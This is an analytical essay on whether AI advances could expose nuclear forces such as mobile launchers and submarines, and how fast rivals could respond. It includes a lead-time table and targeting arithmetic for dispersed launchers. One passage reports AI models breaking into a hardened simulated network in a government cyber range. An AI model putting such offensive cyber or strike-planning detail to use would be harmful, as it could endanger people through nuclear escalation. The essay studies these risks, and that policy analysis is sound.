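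Bracken does not predict lasting nuclear primacy either, because he thinks others will copy any technical advantage or find something better before very long. His view has been fairly consistent. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016), which draws on his work, forecast that the competition between finding mobile missiles and hiding them would be the central arms race for decades. That is close to Winter-Levy and Lalwani's forecast, except that Bracken thinks the side hunting the missiles has recently gained more.

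Goldstein and Salib recount a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could find an opponent's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They are not convinced, because nuclear weapons use fairly primitive technology and have no network connection through which an attacker could hack them directly, although the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. A superintelligence would also need factories to make billions of drones, and a rival might detect those factories before any drones appeared.

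Pimpale relies more on cheap AI labour than on a sudden invention, and allows the leader two to five years. That is slow for a fast AI transition but much quicker than most military construction.

The OpenAI study *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) compares AI that improves gradually with AI that improves abruptly, without choosing a date. It adds an intermediate case, "spiky AI", which is extraordinarily good at a few things. A state that is permanently behind has little reason to attack if the leader's benefits arrive gradually, but it has a stronger reason to try to cripple the leader's AI first if they arrive abruptly and decisively.

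Pruet and colleagues think a state is less likely to act pre-emptively if it believes it has time to respond. Two rivals with identical forces could therefore behave differently if one believed Winter-Levy's forecast of AI progress and the other believed Aschenbrenner's.

### How long a window of vulnerability would last

Winter-Levy frames the dispute as a race between the leader's progress and the rival's adaptation. Suppose an AI breakthrough makes it possible to find hidden launchers. The leader needs D years to deploy it. The rival needs R years to notice and decide what to do, and another B years to do it. The rival is then vulnerable for R + B − D years, if that number is above zero.

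If the leader takes two years to gain the ability to threaten the rival's second strike, and the rival takes a year to notice and three months to hang netting and deploy decoys, the rival finishes nine months before it would be exposed. If the rival relies instead on new silos that take five years to build, it is exposed for four years.

If the leader needs only six months, the same netting and decoys come nine months too late, mostly because the rival spent a year unaware of the breakthrough. Had the rival started on the day of the breakthrough, it would have finished three months before the leader.

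A rival's factories matter most if AI advances slowly, but faster progress would make the rival's spies and routine precautions more important. A state that routinely changed its convoy schedules and practiced using decoys would have begun adapting before it knew about any breakthrough. R may be largest for software improvements, which are hard to detect from outside and would also arrive soonest.

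A rival that fixes a weakness in its second strike may not stay protected. The leader could learn to see through camouflage netting, for example, and the rival would then need another countermeasure. The RAND workshops concluded that the most dangerous time is just after AI creates a new capability, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. Winter-Levy adds that the balance could swing from year to year, which would give the leader a reason to use an advantage before it disappeared.

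### How fast AI results become military capabilities

Cyber operations provide the clearest recent evidence of how quickly AI is advancing. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An AI model had first beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026. AI models went from beating the weak network to beating the hardened one in about eight months, less time than a rival would need for almost any new nuclear weapon.

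The test does not show that AI could stop a nuclear launch. The simulated network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An attacker could not count on either advantage in a nuclear command network. Still, the result weakens any forecast that assumes attackers will remain short of skilled people to search for flaws.

A rival could use similar models to search its own network for flaws. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that models anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by about half a year. A rival that relied on them might find a flaw six months after the leader did. Patching it could take days if the software was easy to update, or much longer if the flaw was in a missile or bunker that technicians had to visit.

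Cryptography is a more worrying example because a rival can't easily tell what has changed. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, confirmed that the companies had restricted access to findings about cryptographic weaknesses and had told the US government about them. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and nothing suggests that they affect nuclear communications.

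A Russian or Chinese officer reading the statement would still know that Washington had information about codes that Moscow and Beijing lacked. Pruet and colleagues list false messages, misperception and escalation among the dangers of compromised communications. A cautious government could change its equipment and send important orders by more than one route, but it would not know which weakness it was repairing. British intelligence once kept similar knowledge secret, having discovered public-key cryptography, the method behind much of today's secure communication, years before others published it.

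Armed forces usually change more slowly than laboratories. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that how well a military absorbs AI matters more than the technology itself, and compared a military that cannot absorb it to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Winter-Levy makes the same argument about a disarming strike, which would require commanders to rewrite their plans and coordinate thousands of steps.

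Slow military adoption of AI is a good reason to doubt that a breakthrough would lead to a first strike within months, but a weaker reason to think that tracking of nuclear launchers will improve slowly. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations less priority than planning, intelligence analysis and other uses. It has already used AI for planning and intelligence analysis in operations in Iran. Launchers would be found through intelligence analysis, so a rival may need to watch adoption there rather than in nuclear operations, where it is slowest. A Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026 also drew attention to the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy, which aims to speed up adoption.

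The evidence is mixed on Winter-Levy and Lalwani's exception, fully automated AI research. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A month later, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and the other 2 per cent. Automated research had not arrived by late 2026, but these results don't rule out a fast transition, given how quickly AI improved at cyber operations.

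### What the evidence does not show about submarines

Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made progress that would have taken a century at the old pace. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one went on its first patrol, sensing technology would be about 50 years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's life.

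The arithmetic is right, but the tenfold increase is an assumption chosen to illustrate the problem. The study gives some reasons to take it seriously. Engineers have long tried to use AI to pick out the faint magnetic trace of a steel hull and combine it with other signals. AI might also help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea, though the study acknowledges that nobody has confirmed such a discovery. Sanchez's estimates of what each kind of sensor could physically detect also give no sign that a magnetic detector would expose submarines across an ocean.

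AI's success in cyber operations is poor evidence of how quickly it could improve submarine detection. A model's attempt to break into a computer network produces a result within seconds and can be repeated thousands of times. Testing a new submarine detector requires ships, instruments, suitable weather and a quiet submarine, and the opponent's submarines are not available for practice. AI could improve the design of each experiment and get more from the data, but it would not make the sea trials themselves run faster.

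Better hacking could help an attacker find submarines without having to detect them through seawater. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest that the attacker might break into the systems a navy uses to track or communicate with its own submarines. A navy can limit this danger by keeping patrol routes off its networks and letting commanders choose their own course. The results published so far therefore give navies reason to worry about their computer security, but they hardly suggest that submarines are becoming easier to detect through the water.

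### What a rival could finish in ten years, two years or six months

How long each response takes depends on what a state already has. The timetable below assumes that the rival starts at once. The time Russia and China would need for the dispersal Pimpale expects on alert is an estimate. The time China would need to ready stored warheads comes from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The other lead times are based on the past Soviet and Chinese programmes named in the table.

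| Response | Precedent | Lead time | Ready in six months? | Ready in two years? | Ready in ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersing existing launchers | Russian and Chinese practice on alert | Hours to days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raising alert by fitting stored warheads | China today | Hours, possibly days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Building a launch-on-warning system | Soviet Union, about 1970 to the early 1980s | About ten years | No | Only if nearly finished already | Probably |
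| Building and filling silos | China, 2020 to 2025 | About five years for the first 100 missiles | No | Few, if any | Yes |
| Adding mobile intercontinental launchers | China, from none in 2006 to 132 in 2026 | Six or seven a year on average | About 3 | About 13 | About 66 |
| Fielding submarines with a new missile | Soviet Union, mid-1960s to the 1970s | Close to ten years | No | No | Perhaps the first few |

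Over those 20 years, China built mobile launchers more slowly than it could have, so a frightened government would probably build them faster than China's average. It would still have to make the missiles, train the crews and build places to keep the missiles.

With ten years' notice, a rival could do almost everything in the table and could choose the safer options, such as putting more missiles at sea, adding ways to send launch orders and leaving its launch procedures unchanged. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's forecast is most convincing in this case, although the competition would be expensive and North Korea might not be able to afford it. The main doubt is whether the leader's own capabilities would keep improving during that time. If sensing research sped up tenfold, a submarine designed at the start of the decade could enter service facing detectors its designers had not foreseen.

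In two years, a rival could finish projects it had already begun but could do little that was new. China could put missiles in more of its empty silos if its factories made them fast enough, and Russia could load more warheads onto its existing missiles. Extra warheads would be most useful on submarines or hidden truck-mounted missiles. Decoys, netting and changes in routine would do more to help the rival's forces survive an attack, and it would have time to practise using them.

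China might also be tempted to rely on its warning system before the system was ready. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz predicts that states will take more risks with AI in their nuclear systems when they are less confident of their second strike. He also describes a period early in a technology's life when people trust it more than they should. A rival with two years to improve its warning system would probably be adding AI during that period. But Horowitz points out that militaries want their systems to work and that leaders dislike giving up control, so fear for the second strike might still not be enough to make them automate a launch.

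A rival with only six months to respond would have to rely on the forces it already had. It could disperse its launchers, put them on higher alert, give officers authority to fire, or prepare to launch on warning if it already had the sensors. It could also make a concession or try to sabotage the leader's AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) warns that a state in this position might feel it had to use its weapons before an attacker found them. One expert at its February roundtable argued that slow decisions can help calm a crisis because they leave time for diplomacy. Most of these military options would shorten that time.

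Dispersal would be the best of these responses, even if the leader could track launchers on the road. If 100 launchers were parked at ten garrisons, the leader could target each garrison with two warheads, using 20 in all. Once the launchers were moving, it would need 300, based on RAND's figure of three large warheads per launcher. The rival could not keep every launcher on the road indefinitely, because vehicles break down and crews need rest, but it could rotate them while it prepared decoys.

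A six-month breakthrough would be unlikely to expose every kind of nuclear weapon at once. Better image analysis might find missile trucks, and better hacking might delay launch orders, while submarines already at sea stayed hidden. Russia could probably still retaliate from its submarines if it could get an order to them. China would have much less in reserve, and a few attack submarines might be enough to threaten its missile submarines at sea. North Korea has no comparable submarine force, so it could lose almost its entire arsenal if its land-based weapons were suddenly exposed.
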